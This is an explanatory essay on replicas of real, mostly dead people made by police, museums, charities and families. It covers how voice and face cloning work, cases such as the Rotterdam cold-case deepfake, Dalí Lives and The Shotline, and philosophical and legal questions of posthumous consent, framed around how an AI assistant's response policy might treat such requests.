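# Should an AI assistant help legitimate institutions fabricate likenesses of real people?

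## What do institutions and families ask an AI assistant to make?

A *replica* is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It copies the person's *likeness*, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. That person, living or dead, is the replica's *subject*. Replicas are best known as deepfakes, used for fraud and harassment, but police forces, museums, charities and bereaved families also want them, often of people who have died, and for purposes most people would call good.

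Such a request can go to an AI assistant, a general-purpose program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in conversation and can operate other software. How the assistant should respond depends a good deal on what the technology does and who else contributes to the result.

### Making a voice and a face

A voice-cloning system takes a short recording of someone and a written text, and returns audio of that text in the person's voice. Current systems need a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). A clip this short is enough because the system has already learned how human voices vary (the one in that paper learned from 581,000 hours of audio). It uses the clip only to select one of the many voices it can already produce.

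*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to put a chosen voice into a generated scene. The researchers began with a model that generates video and soundtrack together from a written description, starting with random noise and removing it in steps until a scene remains. They put a compressed copy of a reference clip of the voice in front of the unfinished soundtrack and held it fixed, so that the new audio had to match it. A second program reduced the clip to 1,024 numbers describing the speaker, which the model used to adjust every piece of new audio. In training, the reference clips lasted between 1.2 and 4 seconds.

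Across 674 test samples, the larger of their two models resembled the real speakers more closely than all five rival systems. But it got nearly 6 per cent of words wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for the rivals that produce only speech, and it occasionally added words that weren't in the text. Anyone who commissions a replica from a model like this should listen to all of it before showing it to an audience.

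Commercial advice on length is similar. *How many voice samples should I upload for Instant Voice Cloning?*, a help page from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, mentions excellent results from 30 seconds of audio and little gain beyond two or three minutes. Recording quality matters most. For a family whose only source is a crackling voicemail, the crackle is probably a bigger obstacle than the recording's length.

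Animating a face can take even less material. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) defines the usual task as turning one reference image and an audio track into a lifelike talking video. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one system that edits only the mouth region, another that predicts expression and head pose, and a third that animates the upper body, including the hands, from a single picture. In *VASA-3D*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a three-dimensional head from one portrait and animated it from speech at up to 75 frames per second, fast enough for live conversation. A single photograph doesn't show how a man smiled or tilted his head when he talked, so the system fills that in from footage of other people.

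Three years ago, making a likeness took much more source material. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Lee Byeong-hwal, a South Korean with terminal cancer, had asked the startup DeepBrain AI to build his replica from several hours of video. *AI “grief videos” turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea* (Kim, 2026) describes a Seoul company, Vaice, that needs only a few photos and short voice samples and charges about $390 for a basic video of three to five minutes.

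The change affects consent as well as price. Someone who sits for hours of filming knows what the film is for, so under the old method the subject had usually given *prior consent*, which is permission given while alive for this kind of use. Almost every family has a few photos and a voice sample of a relative, but having them doesn't mean the relative agreed to this use.

### Fixed words and live answers

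In a *scripted replica*, a person decides the wording in advance, though an assistant may help draft it. Vaice works this way, and its clients usually write the scripts. One client, Lee Geon Hui, had a replica of his grandfather, who died before Lee was born, apologise to Lee's father for opposing his choice of career.

An *interactive replica* generates new answers in conversation. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of Talk to TR, a life-size replica of Theodore Roosevelt that Microsoft and the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library built as a museum exhibit. A visitor holds down a button and asks a question, which speech-recognition software turns into text. A language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots, receives the text along with standing instructions on Roosevelt's values and diction and a list of modern words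 to avoid. It can also draw on passages from the curator-reviewed part of an archive of some 300,000 records. A synthetic voice, which the team trained on an actor's studio recordings, reads the model's reply aloud while a separate service animates the face. On average, the first words come 2.8 seconds after the visitor lets go of the button.

In the paper's worked example, someone asks the Roosevelt figure about social media. The software looks for a parallel in Roosevelt's life, picks one of 108 curated stories, retrieves supporting passages, and has the figure reply that in his day the newspapers were his bully pulpit. The source material is genuine, but Roosevelt never held the opinion on social media that the figure gives. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) coined their title phrase for systems like this, which produce new content, whereas earlier memorials could only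 repeat what a person had left behind.

No one can approve these answers in advance, because each is generated only after a visitor asks a question. Wang and colleagues run three layers of safety checks, but they designed them to run alongside the speech without delaying it, so the simulated Roosevelt may be partway through a bad sentence before a filter catches it. Vaice's chief executive told Kim he was cautious about launching a chatbot for much the same reason, since his staff could not supervise the conversations as they happened.

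An exhibit can be conversational without being a replica, though. In New Dimensions in Testimony, an earlier project that Wang and colleagues discuss, museum visitors ask questions and software chooses replies from clips that Holocaust survivors recorded. This is not a replica because the survivors really said the words. The system cannot properly answer questions outside the recorded set.

### What the assistant contributes

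Some models, such as the one from Mikheev and colleagues, can generate the sound and video themselves. An assistant without that ability can send the script, photo and voice clip to another company's video or voice tool and return the finished file. It can also write the words the subject will speak, or just give advice, such as telling a museum which software to buy or a son how to clean up an old tape.

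Writing the words is often the most innocent of these requests. Novelists and screenwriters regularly invent speeches for the dead, and a script on paper fools nobody. But rendering a script as video is now cheap, and the script is the part that attributes a thought to a particular person. An assistant that declines to produce the video but writes the whole speech has still done much of the fabrication.

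In an interactive replica, the assistant's model may write every line live. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes the Dalí Museum's talking Salvador Dalí, which pairs GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with a synthetic voice trained on archival audio. The model also needs little preparation. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people chat by text with a version of someone they had lost. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer as the dead person, gave it only what each participant had told them in a short survey and at the start of the session, and found that its replies needed only light editing. A text chat is not a replica in the sense used here, because it has no face or voice, but connecting a voice tool would make it one.

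### Provider, operator, requester

The *provider* is the company that trains the model and sets its rules, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An *operator* is a business or public body, such as a grief-video startup, that builds a service on the provider's model and gives it further instructions. The *requester* is the person or body asking the assistant for help. One organisation can hold two roles. A museum that asks an assistant to help plan a talking portrait is a requester, and it also becomes an operator if the portrait runs on the same model when it opens to the public.

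Providers have the most authority. OpenAI divides its rules into a small set that neither developers nor users can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. A provider can also cut off an operator's access. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) recount how OpenAI temporarily withdrew its GPT-3 model from Project December, a service on which a man had talked with a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI said it was worried about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent.

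The requester knows who the subject was and what the family wants. An operator can meet its customers and ask for documents. The provider's model usually has only the words and files that somebody sends it. Once a finished video leaves the service, the provider can't control who crops it or where it goes.

The person being replicated has no authority over the assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh. A replica's subject belongs with the third parties and, if dead, cannot object.

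### Four requests

Four invented requests cover most of the ground.

**Request A.** A police force wants a one-minute video in which a murdered teenager appeals for witnesses. Detectives have written the script and the family has agreed.

**Request B.** A museum wants an interactive portrait of a painter who died forty years ago. Visitors will ask it questions. The painter's estate has agreed, and a panel on the wall will explain what the portrait is.

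**Request C.** A charity wants a fundraising film in which a child who died, identified by name, speaks to donors. The charity supplies a script and does not mention the parents.

**Request D.** A daughter wants a message in her dead father's voice, for herself alone. She has some old voicemails and has written down what she would like to hear.

| Request | Audience | Words | Label | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
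| A. Police appeal | Public | Scripted | Not mentioned | Family agrees; teenager's wishes unknown |
| B. Painter's portrait | Public | Interactive | Wall panel | Estate agrees; painter's wishes unknown |
| C. Charity film | Public | Scripted | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| D. Father's message | One listener | Scripted | None, but the listener ordered it | Father's wishes unknown |

A *label* is a notice, seen or heard by the audience, that the material is synthetic. A *provenance record* is machine-readable data attached to a file, describing how the file was made and edited, and viewers may never notice it. In D, a label seems pointless if the daughter is the only listener, but much less so if she forwards the file to her brother.

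Agreement in the table means *proxy consent*, which is permission from relatives, an estate or another representative when the subject is dead or incapable. None of the four requests comes with the subject's prior consent. The painter in B could hardly have given it, because the technology didn't exist until decades after the painter's death. In D, the daughter making the request is also the relative one would normally ask for permission, so her agreement adds no independent check.

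All four subjects are dead, so an assistant can't suggest that the requester ask for their consent, and the subjects can't lose money or a job to a false recording. If the father in D were alive, someone could use the voice message to empty his bank account.

Spitale and Germani sort replicas of the dead along nine dimensions, including several that the table leaves out, such as where the source material came from and who may later revise or retire the replica. The question of who may revise or retire it matters most for B, because the portrait will keep producing new sentences as long as the museum runs it.

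### Why good intentions do not settle it

A case in O’Grady (2026), *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, suggests that an assistant should not decide whether to help based only on who is asking and why. The family of Christopher Pelkey, an Arizona man killed in a road-rage incident, showed the sentencing judge a video in which his likeness spoke words that his sister had carefully written. The family was grieving and sincere, and the setting was a courtroom, but in September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence. Its judges said the trial judge had made a "fundamental error" by admitting the video and giving it weight in sentencing.

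The classicist Kathleen Coleman, speaking on a panel with Pelkey's sister, objected that whoever writes the script has total control over what the dead person says, however sure the writer is of getting it right. "Nobody is ever completely predictable," she said. A good purpose can make this problem worse. The charity in C needs donations, and the lines that raise the most money may not be lines the child would have spoken.

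Another problem is that many people send the same model the same kind of request, so how it responds amounts to a *response policy*, a rule for how it treats everyone who sends that kind of request. Request D might come from a grieving daughter or from a fraudster who has a recording of a living man, and the two messages could be identical.

A policy can therefore lead to *wrongful help*, which means assisting with a request that the policy should have declined, or *wrongful refusal*, which means declining one that it should have allowed. Refusing everything avoids only the first, and Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". Thirty seconds of a man's voice do not show whether he is dead, so an assistant that accepts every request like D helps the fraudster as well as the daughter, and one that refuses them all turns both away.

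## What happened when police, museums and charities made replicas?

Request A, the police appeal, closely resembles a film that the Rotterdam police released in May 2022 about Sedar Soares. Soares, a 13-year-old footballer, was shot dead in 2003 while throwing snowballs with friends in a metro station car park.

Police, museums and charities that have made replicas mostly report *outputs*, the immediate responses they can count, such as tips, visitors and press coverage. There is much less evidence about *outcomes*, the results they wanted, such as a conviction, a visitor who learned something, or money for a cause.

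### The Rotterdam film

In the film, Sedar's likeness carries a ball across a football pitch while his family, friends and former teachers form a guard of honour. *'World first': Dutch police use 'deepfake' video in appeal over boy's murder* (Holroyd, 2022) quotes his closing line as "Do you know more? Then speak now." A voice-over calls him "my darling brother" and says he has come back to life for the film, according to Expatica. The police also told the press that it was a deepfake, so they were not trying to pass it off as old footage.

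The police had to put the idea to Sedar's family. Daan Annegarn, a detective on the national investigation communications team, said that this meant crossing a threshold and that the family had to support it fully (Dataconomy, 2022). *Police create deepfake video of murdered teenage boy* (ITV News, 2022) reports that the family gave permission. Sedar's sister Janet told the press that if this didn't get to people, she didn't know what would.

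Annegarn also said that, according to science, personal appeals to witnesses and perpetrators work. That may be true, but it supports personal appeals in general, and Janet could have made one as herself. The police had never made a deepfake before, so he could say only that they were convinced this one would help.

Tips arrived within a day. Holroyd reports a dozen and Expatica reports "dozens", and both cite the same police spokeswoman, Lillian van Duijvenbode. She called the response very positive but said the police hadn't yet checked whether the leads were usable.

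The case appears to be unsolved. BBC's *Deepfake of murdered teen created to aid cold case* noted that the killer was still unknown when the film came out, and no arrest seems to have followed. The arrest reported in DutchNews.nl's *Man arrested in Sweden for Rotterdam murder in 2003* (2025) was for a different killing in the same city and year. That victim was from Tunisia, and police found their suspect through a DNA match.

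Even an arrest would have been hard to credit to the replica. According to DutchNews.nl's *Police use deepfake video to try to solve 2003 murder* (2022), a cold case team had reopened the investigation 18 months earlier, after new information discredited the theory that an angry motorist shot Sedar for hitting his car with a snowball. The police now thought a stray bullet had hit him during a robbery between criminal gangs. They also offered a €40,000 reward, and a television documentary accompanied the appeal. Any of these, rather than the replica, might have prompted a witness to come forward after 19 years.

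*Creepy or helpful?*, a press commentary, called the film a creepy thing for police to do and ethically grey, but said catching the killer would be "incredible". It also quoted Seattle University researchers who had argued in 2020 that deepfakes are ultimately about deceit. That objection doesn't fit this film very well, because the police disclosed what they had done. More awkwardly, although the replica was disclosed, made with consent and apparently well made, it may not have achieved the purpose that justified making it.

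### The hologram in Amsterdam

In November 2024 the Amsterdam police put a life-size, computer-generated figure of Bernadett "Betty" Szabó behind a window in the city's red-light district for a week. Szabó, a 19-year-old Hungarian sex worker, had been stabbed to death in a brothel there 15 years earlier. At intervals the figure leaned forward and breathed on the glass, revealing the word "help", according to DutchReview's *This hologram of a murdered teenager is being projected*.

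The replica's one-word script attributed few thoughts to the woman it depicted, but the police also chose her pose and her clothes, denim shorts and a leopard-print bra, and displayed her in a red-light window. A replica can misrepresent someone by what it shows them doing as well as what it has them say, and a reviewer who checked only the script would miss any misrepresentation in the visuals.

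It is also less obvious who could have agreed on Szabó's behalf. She had given birth three months before she died, and her son grew up in a foster family without knowing her.

After the first day, the police said that the hologram had provided several clues, according to NL Times' *Hologram of murdered sex worker Betty attracts attention, new clues* (2024). DutchNews.nl's *Murdered sex worker hologram results in dozens of tips* (2024) reported that they had dozens of tips by the end of the week, but none that solved the case. The police later asked Hungary for legal assistance so that they could speak to someone there who, a lawyer said, had information about the murder. NL Times doesn't connect that lead to the hologram, and the €30,000 reward could equally have prompted it.

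The most concrete progress came in October 2025, when the Dutch forensic institute matched DNA preserved from 2009 to two people, both probably clients of Szabó's. DutchNews.nl's *Two DNA matches found Amsterdam sex worker cold case* (2025) attributes the matches to new forensic techniques. The publicity may have helped indirectly by keeping detectives and money on the case, but nobody has shown that it did.

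In February 2026 two forensic investigators who had worked on the hologram lectured about it to students in Leiden. Universiteit Leiden's *From holograms to case file analysis* (2026) calls the project a last-ditch attempt to solve the crime and does not report that it was solved.

Anne Dreijer-Heemskerk of the Amsterdam cold case team has said that media attention solves two-thirds of cases like this. If that is roughly right, a hologram could help just by getting into the newspapers, as this one did in several countries. Because the murder happened in a district full of foreign visitors, coverage abroad might reach someone with information. But some of the coverage came from the novelty of Rotterdam's "world first" film and the strange sight of Amsterdam's window, and the tenth replica of a victim probably wouldn't make the news abroad.

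### What can an image tell a witness?

It is unclear whether "dozens of tips" is more than an ordinary appeal would have brought in, because there is no figure for comparison in either case. Other cases are a poor guide, since the number of tips depends heavily on what the police are asking. In August 2018 the Dutch police received more than 1,000 tips about the 1998 murder of 11-year-old Nicky Verstappen, according to NL Times. They had just identified a suspect who was still at large, so the public had a particular man to look for.

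This matters for replicas because a talking victim doesn't give the public any new information about the killer. All it can do is make somebody who already knows something more willing to come forward. Pictures of suspects work differently. In a 2025 appeal, Politie, the Dutch police's own website, published a 3D model of an unknown rapist, built from what his victim remembered. It cited a sexual offence case from 2021 in which an acquaintance of the perpetrator recognised him from such a model. Here the image itself supplied the missing fact, and the police could trace the result back to it. (A model like this isn't a replica in the sense used here, since it shows what a man may look like and doesn't put words or actions into his mouth.)

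Public appeals can also succeed without making the victim appear to speak. INTERPOL's *Tip-off leads to identification of German woman in Dutch cold case* describes a woman whom a walker found dead in the dunes near Wassenaar in 2004. The Dutch authorities added her to Identify Me, an international appeal for names of unidentified women, in 2024. A tip the next year led investigators to the German city of Bottrop, and DNA confirmed that she was Eva Maria Pommer. Security Management's review of Dutch police results for 2025 credits the same campaign with identifying three women. It also credits DNA work with an arrest and a conviction in old sexual offence cases.

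So if a police force sent Request A, an assistant could fairly say that such films have attracted tips. It would have no basis for saying that they catch killers, or that this film would work better than the same appeal made by the teenager's mother. The force may still decide that a small chance is worth taking, especially if everything else has failed. But the family should hear that the chance is small before they agree, because hope of an arrest is probably their main reason for agreeing.

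### Museums

The Dalí Museum in St Petersburg, Florida, opened *Dalí Lives* in May 2019, thirty years after the painter's death. Working with the advertising agency Goodby Silverstein & Partners, the museum trained a face-swapping system on archive footage of Dalí and laid the generated face over an actor's performance. On tall screens, the replica talked about Dalí's life, remarked on the weather and offered to take a selfie with visitors. Some of its lines came from Dalí's own words and others were new. Visitors could choose what to hear, but the replica was scripted, with every line settled before the exhibition opened.

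The museum's publicity drew on Dalí's own remarks about not entirely dying. Those remarks weren't consent to a talking likeness, although he was probably one of the twentieth-century painters least likely to object. The painter in Request B may have been a recluse who hated interviews, so an assistant shouldn't treat the Dalí case as permission to recreate anyone else.

Newspapers and technology sites covered *Dalí Lives* widely, so it worked as publicity. An art museum presumably also wants visitors to look at the paintings for longer or understand them better, but neither the coverage nor the selfies show whether they did.

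The museum's later talking Dalí runs on GPT-4 and answers whatever visitors ask. Open-ended questions create a new difficulty, which the Musée d'Orsay in Paris encountered with *Bonjour Vincent*, an interactive Van Gogh that accompanied its 2023 exhibition on the painter's last months. The developers drew on his letters, which are unusually full and frank, but visitors kept asking why he had killed himself. No letter could contain Van Gogh's considered view of his own death, and a careless answer might harm a visitor who was thinking about suicide, so the developers had to steer the figure's replies on that subject. This was probably wise, but it meant that the replies to the question visitors most wanted to ask reflected modern safety concerns more than Van Gogh's own views.

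In one online experiment, 332 Americans either read first-person accounts by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie or watched deepfakes deliver them. The readers remembered more and found the accounts more truthful, both immediately and a week later. *Resurrecting Historical Figures* gave 813 participants the same narrative as either deepfake video or text. Its findings raise doubts about the usual expectation that video is more persuasive. Participants also identified with Einstein more than with Curie, and enjoyed him more.

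These results count against the assumption that a face and voice must teach better, but they don't settle the question for museums. Participants in an online experiment read the text because that is their task, whereas museum visitors can walk past a wall panel. If ten times as many people stop for the talking painter, the museum might teach more overall even if each of them remembers less. Someone would have to measure this in a gallery.

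### Recorded answers

The USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of genocide testimony at the University of Southern California, took a different approach with New Dimensions in Testimony, which answers museum visitors' questions with recordings of survivors. The foundation and its partners filmed each survivor answering a very large number of questions over several days. Pinchas Gutter, who survived Majdanek and several other camps, was the first to take part.

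Gutter chose his words and knew what the recordings were for, which no family or estate can arrange for someone already dead. But the recordings couldn't answer every question. In an early trial, with human operators choosing the clips, his statements directly addressed at least 58 per cent of the questions people asked. The researchers used the failures to work out what was missing, then recorded more answers with Gutter, whereas a generative system would have invented them.

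Testimony is valuable mostly because the witness actually said it. Holocaust deniers already claim that survivors made things up, and a museum that plays an invented answer in a survivor's voice gives them a real example. The Jerusalem Post describes AI versions of dead survivors, some of whom had shared their memories while alive, that warn about fascism. Even if the warnings are sound, a listener can't tell which parts are evidence about the past and which were written recently by someone else.

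A museum planning a portrait of a living painter could follow the Shoah Foundation's example and record the painter in a studio. For the dead painter in Request B, the nearest equivalent is a system that searches old interviews and plays the relevant clip, with a curator or narrator covering what the interviews don't. An assistant can suggest this before the museum has paid for a generative figure. The exhibit will be duller if the painter gave few interviews.

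### Campaigns that speak for victims

Campaigners make AI replicas of victims often enough that researchers have named the practice. BFHU's *Artificially Alive* describes a study that sorts AI resurrections into three types. One of them, "sociopoliticisation", covers victims of violence whose replicas testify or protest.

Two gun-control groups, March For Our Lives and Change the Ref, launched *The Shotline* in the United States on 14 February 2024. They worked with bereaved families to recreate the voices of six people who had died by gunfire. Visitors to a website chose a voice and entered their postcode, and the system telephoned their representative in Congress and played the message. One voice belonged to Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, exactly six years before the launch. His message told the listener that he had died and that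 his parents had used AI to recreate his voice, so nobody could remove the label without cutting part of the speech.

Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, founded Change the Ref, so the campaigners who requested the replica were also the relatives whose permission anyone else would have sought. They plainly loved their son and may well have known what he would have said about guns, but nobody was responsible for asking whether he would have wanted to say it this way.

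In August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN presenter Jim Acosta interviewed an interactive replica of Joaquin that the parents had commissioned. Acosta told his audience beforehand that it was a replica. When he asked it how to solve gun violence, it recommended a mix of stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. Many viewers found the interview ghoulish, and some pointed out that Acosta could have spoken to living survivors of the Parkland shooting. Manuel Oliver answered that people upset by the AI were missing the real problem, which was that someone had shot his son.

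He has a point about proportion, but the critics' suggestion is also good. A living survivor can describe what happened in the building, object to a question, or change her mind. The replica used a dead teenager's face to give an answer on gun policy that almost any chatbot might have given. *The Shotline* is easier to defend because the families had at least settled the words in advance.

Campaigners can count calls and views, but a member of Congress can receive thousands of calls without changing a vote, and the only staff who listen to the end may be those whose legislators already agree with the caller. The interview also drew a great deal of press coverage, much of it about whether the interview should have happened.

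David Beckham's malaria film of April 2019 avoided the consent problem because Beckham was alive and took part. The charity Malaria No More UK filmed him making an appeal, and the company Synthesia altered his mouth so that he seemed to speak nine languages. The voices belonged to other people, including malaria survivors and doctors, and the charity publicised how it had made the film. Beckham could read the script beforehand and see the result. He could also have complained publicly if he disliked it, a protection that none of the four invented requests offers.

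Beckham's film invited people to add their voices to a petition for more action against malaria. At a conference in October 2019, governments and other donors pledged about $14 billion to the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The film probably deserves little of the credit, because many governments, charities and diplomats had also been working towards the conference.

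Two studies give more direct evidence of how audiences react. *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* analyses user comments on a deepfake campaign against intimate partner violence. The comments show what worried or moved the people who wrote them, but not whether anyone sought help or reported an abuser. WTF Fun Fact's *New Deepfake Research*, a popular summary, describes a study in which researchers showed about 2,000 people digitally revived victims of drunk driving and domestic violence. The message had little effect, and reactions were more negative than positive. This second-hand account on a trivia site deserves only modest weight, but it bears more directly on Request C than Beckham's film does, and it should make a charity less confident that using a dead child's face will raise money.

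### A fair comparison

None of the police appeals, exhibits or campaigns described here included a comparison with an ordinary version that had no replica. The best evidence that a replica changed an official decision comes from the Pelkey courtroom video. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the appeal court threw out the sentence in that case.

Arrests in cold cases are too rare for police to test replicas practically by choosing at random which cases get one. Suppose that 10 per cent of ordinary appeals lead to an arrest within two years, and that a replica would raise this to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need nearly 700 cases in each group, or about 1,400 appeals in total, which is more than any single police force is likely to run.

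A police force could still learn something from a single case by splitting the audience. It would make two films with the same facts, length and reward, one with the victim's replica and one with a relative speaking beside a photograph. An advertising system would show each film to a random half of the people it reached online, and each film would carry its own telephone number and web link. Detectives would grade each tip without knowing which film had prompted it, for example by whether it named a person or gave them something to check. The force would compare useful tips per 100,000 viewers and record any later arrest as a secondary result.

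People share films, so some would see both under this design. It would also miss the effect of news coverage, which may be most of what a replica achieves. To measure that effect, forces could pool their cases and choose at random which appeals to launch with a replica, then compare the useful tips in each group. They would have to continue the trial after journalists lost interest, since early results would partly reflect the novelty of replicas.

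Charities can compare versions more easily, because they already send different versions of an appeal to random parts of a mailing list. For Request C, the comparison film could use a narrator, or a parent who wanted to speak. The charity should track donations for a year and count complaints and cancelled subscriptions, because a film that shocks people into giving once may also drive away regular donors.

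A museum could alternate weeks between the talking replica of the painter and a well-made film of archive clips, then contact visitors a month later. It should ask them what they remember, and also test whether they can tell the painter's real statements from ones the replica made up. Visitors could enjoy an exhibit and remember it well, but still believe the painter said things he never said.

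## Can the dead be wronged, and who can consent for them?

A talking portrait that gives visitors false beliefs about a painter wrongs the visitors. It is harder to say whether it also wrongs the painter, because he is dead. The answer affects whose permission a requester needs. If nobody can wrong the dead, only living people have to agree, and the requester can ask them.

### Is anyone left to harm?

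Most people talk as if the dead can be wronged. The book chapter *Posthumous harms* lists the usual examples, such as speaking ill of the dead, ignoring their reasonable wishes and breaking deathbed promises.

Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who died in 270 BC, argued that neither death nor anything that happens afterwards can be bad for the person who dies. He reasoned that something can be bad for a person only if the person experiences it, and the dead experience nothing because they no longer exist. Epicurus wanted to cure people of the fear of dying, but his argument would also mean that a police force could make a likeness of a murdered teenager say anything it liked without harming the teenager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes his argument as perhaps the most influential case against the view that death can harm the person who dies.

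In a 1970 essay, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked the first step. Suppose a man's friends betray him behind his back but are polite to his face, and he never finds out. Nagel thought this was still a misfortune for the man. He argued that discovering the betrayal would make the man unhappy only because it was already bad for him, so the unhappiness can't be what makes it bad. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* gives a similar example, in which someone catches a fatal disease but is killed by a bus before any symptoms appear.

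Nagel's betrayed man is alive, though, so it is clear who suffers the misfortune. It is not clear who suffers it when the person is dead. George Pitcher, whom Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*, asked, "How is it possible for so much dust to be wronged?" Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both answered in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive, whom Pitcher called the ante-mortem person. She had interests that extended past her death, such as wanting her children to do well or her reputation to stay good. Feinberg understood harm as a setback to someone's interests, and an event can set back interests like these whether or not she is alive to notice.

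One objection is that a replica made today could harm a painter who died forty years ago only by changing the past. Pitcher replied that a later event can make an earlier description true without causing anything in the past. If the world ended under the next American president, the current one would already be the second-to-last, although nobody could know it yet. In the same way, if a replica makes the painter praise a regime he loathed, it was already true during his life that his reputation would suffer this way.

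Critics think this view makes harm too easy to inflict, since the replica changes nothing about the painter's life as he lived it. Another objection draws on Derek Parfit's work on past desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the dead have only past desires, and past desires may carry no weight. A man who wanted to drive trains when he was seven loses nothing at forty by working in a bank. The usual reply is that he changed his mind, whereas the painter loathed the regime until he died. That seems right, but it won't persuade someone who is certain that harm has to make a difference to the life itself.

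The case for requiring consent may not depend on the claim that the dead can be harmed. Pitcher began with the weaker claim that they can be *wronged*, which Hauskeller (2017) calls less controversial. If a woman makes her brother promise never to make a replica of her, and he makes one a month after her funeral, many people who doubt that he has harmed her would still say he has wronged her.

### Duties to the living

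Duties concerning the dead may really be duties to living people. *Postmortem Privacy*, a Michigan Law Review article, bases rights after death partly on the interests of the "relational-living", the people whose lives are closely connected to the dead person's, and partly on society's interest in treating the dead with respect. Everyone will die, so everyone has some stake in how people treat the dead.

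The public may also object to the use itself. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* reports that the researchers Divon and Pentzold use the term "spectral labor" for extracting value from dead people's photos, voices and posts without consent. They worry, among other things, that someone will make a victim relive a trauma repeatedly for political or instructional ends. A person can find this ugly without believing that the victim feels anything.

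In Request A, the police appeal, an Epicurean would consider only living people, asking for example whether the film might upset the teenager's friends or help catch someone who could kill again. A diary entry in which the teenager begged never to appear in such a film would not matter in itself.

Someone who agreed with Pitcher would care a great deal about the diary. Without a diary, she would have to ask what mattered to the teenager, and the answer could favour the film. Most people want their families to be safe, and if events after death can defeat an interest, they can presumably also serve one. But if the teenager had been terrified of the gang that killed him, he might have cared most about keeping it from noticing his younger brother.

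If the police owe their duty to the survivors, the family's agreement is nearly enough, provided that it includes everyone the film would hurt. If they owe it to the public, the family can't waive it alone. Strangers might reasonably object to the police using the likeness of every murdered child in an advertisement, even if the parents are willing.

An assistant can try to find out what the subject wanted without deciding which philosopher is right. This takes little effort, and it matters on every view except the strictest Epicurean one, since survivors and the public usually care about the subject's wishes too.

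### A murdered child

Permission can come from the subject before death, from an inference about what the subject would have wanted, or from relatives. A requester can also argue that the public interest justifies going ahead without permission.

Consent is clearest when the person gives it before dying. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with the company Eternos on an interactive replica of himself. He recorded 300 phrases for its voice and discussed the project publicly, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recount in *Beloved Afterlives*. A murder victim doesn't get the warning that gave Bommer time to consent. Even if a child had agreed beforehand, that agreement would carry little weight, because children can't make binding decisions about far smaller things.

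When a patient is unconscious, doctors ask the family what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. If the patient never had settled views, as with a small child, they consider the patient's best interests instead. Neither standard works well for a dead child. Sedar Soares, the boy in the Rotterdam film, was 13 in 2003 and can't have had an opinion about deepfakes, and he has no future health or happiness to protect. His family could truthfully say that he loved football, which is good evidence about how to portray him but much weaker evidence about whether to portray him at all.

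That leaves the parents, who make most decisions for a living child and seem the natural people to make this one. But if a living child's parents decide badly, a teacher, a doctor or a court can step in. After the child's death, there may be nobody to do that unless the police or the assistant asks a few questions.

The public interest is very strong when a murderer is still free. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, a California Law Review article, argues for a narrow right against unauthorised "reanimations" that yields to the critical interests of the living when necessary. Police might have to rely on such an exception if the child had no relatives, or if detectives suspected a relative.

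The condition "when necessary" is hard to meet. Neither Dutch case showed that a replica brings in more tips than an ordinary appeal. If the parents refuse, a detective can stand beside a photograph and ask the same question. Police can therefore rarely claim to need the replica, and an assistant that learns a parent has refused should offer to help with the ordinary appeal.

### Greta Garbo sells ball bearings

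In autumn 2026 SKF, a Swedish ball-bearing maker, released an advertisement starring a replica of Greta Garbo. Garbo, one of the most famous film stars of the 1930s, gave up films and public life in 1941 and died in 1990. Reuters' *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* (2026) reports that SKF developed the advertisement with her estate and family.

Because of copyright, the makers used no archive photographs or footage of her. They generated images of her from written prompts and animated them with other software. The only archive material they put into the AI was her voice from an early film, for which SKF obtained permission, and a human actor helped with pacing and cadence. Permission to use someone's pictures is therefore separate from permission to depict the person. An assistant that asked only whether SKF had the rights to its photographs would have had nothing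 to check, because no photographs were used.

Garbo, like the painter in Request B, died too early to give prior consent. Her known wishes are a better guide than a child's would be, though they are inconsistent. As a teenager she appeared in a film that promoted Swedish industries, including SKF, so she was once willing to do this kind of work. Later she avoided the press for decades. Embankment Films' *The truth about my great-aunt Greta Garbo* describes how she cut off friends whom reporters pursued for stories. But in 1948 she told the photographer Cecil Beaton that she had been stupid not to take more part in life.

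SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026), an online essay, quotes a correction that Life magazine printed in 1955. In it, Garbo denied ever saying that she wanted to be alone. She had said only that she wanted "to be let alone". The evidence suggests that she wanted company but wanted to choose it herself. This probably counts against the advertisement, but it isn't conclusive, since a person who hated photographers in life might not mind an engineering company using her face after her death.

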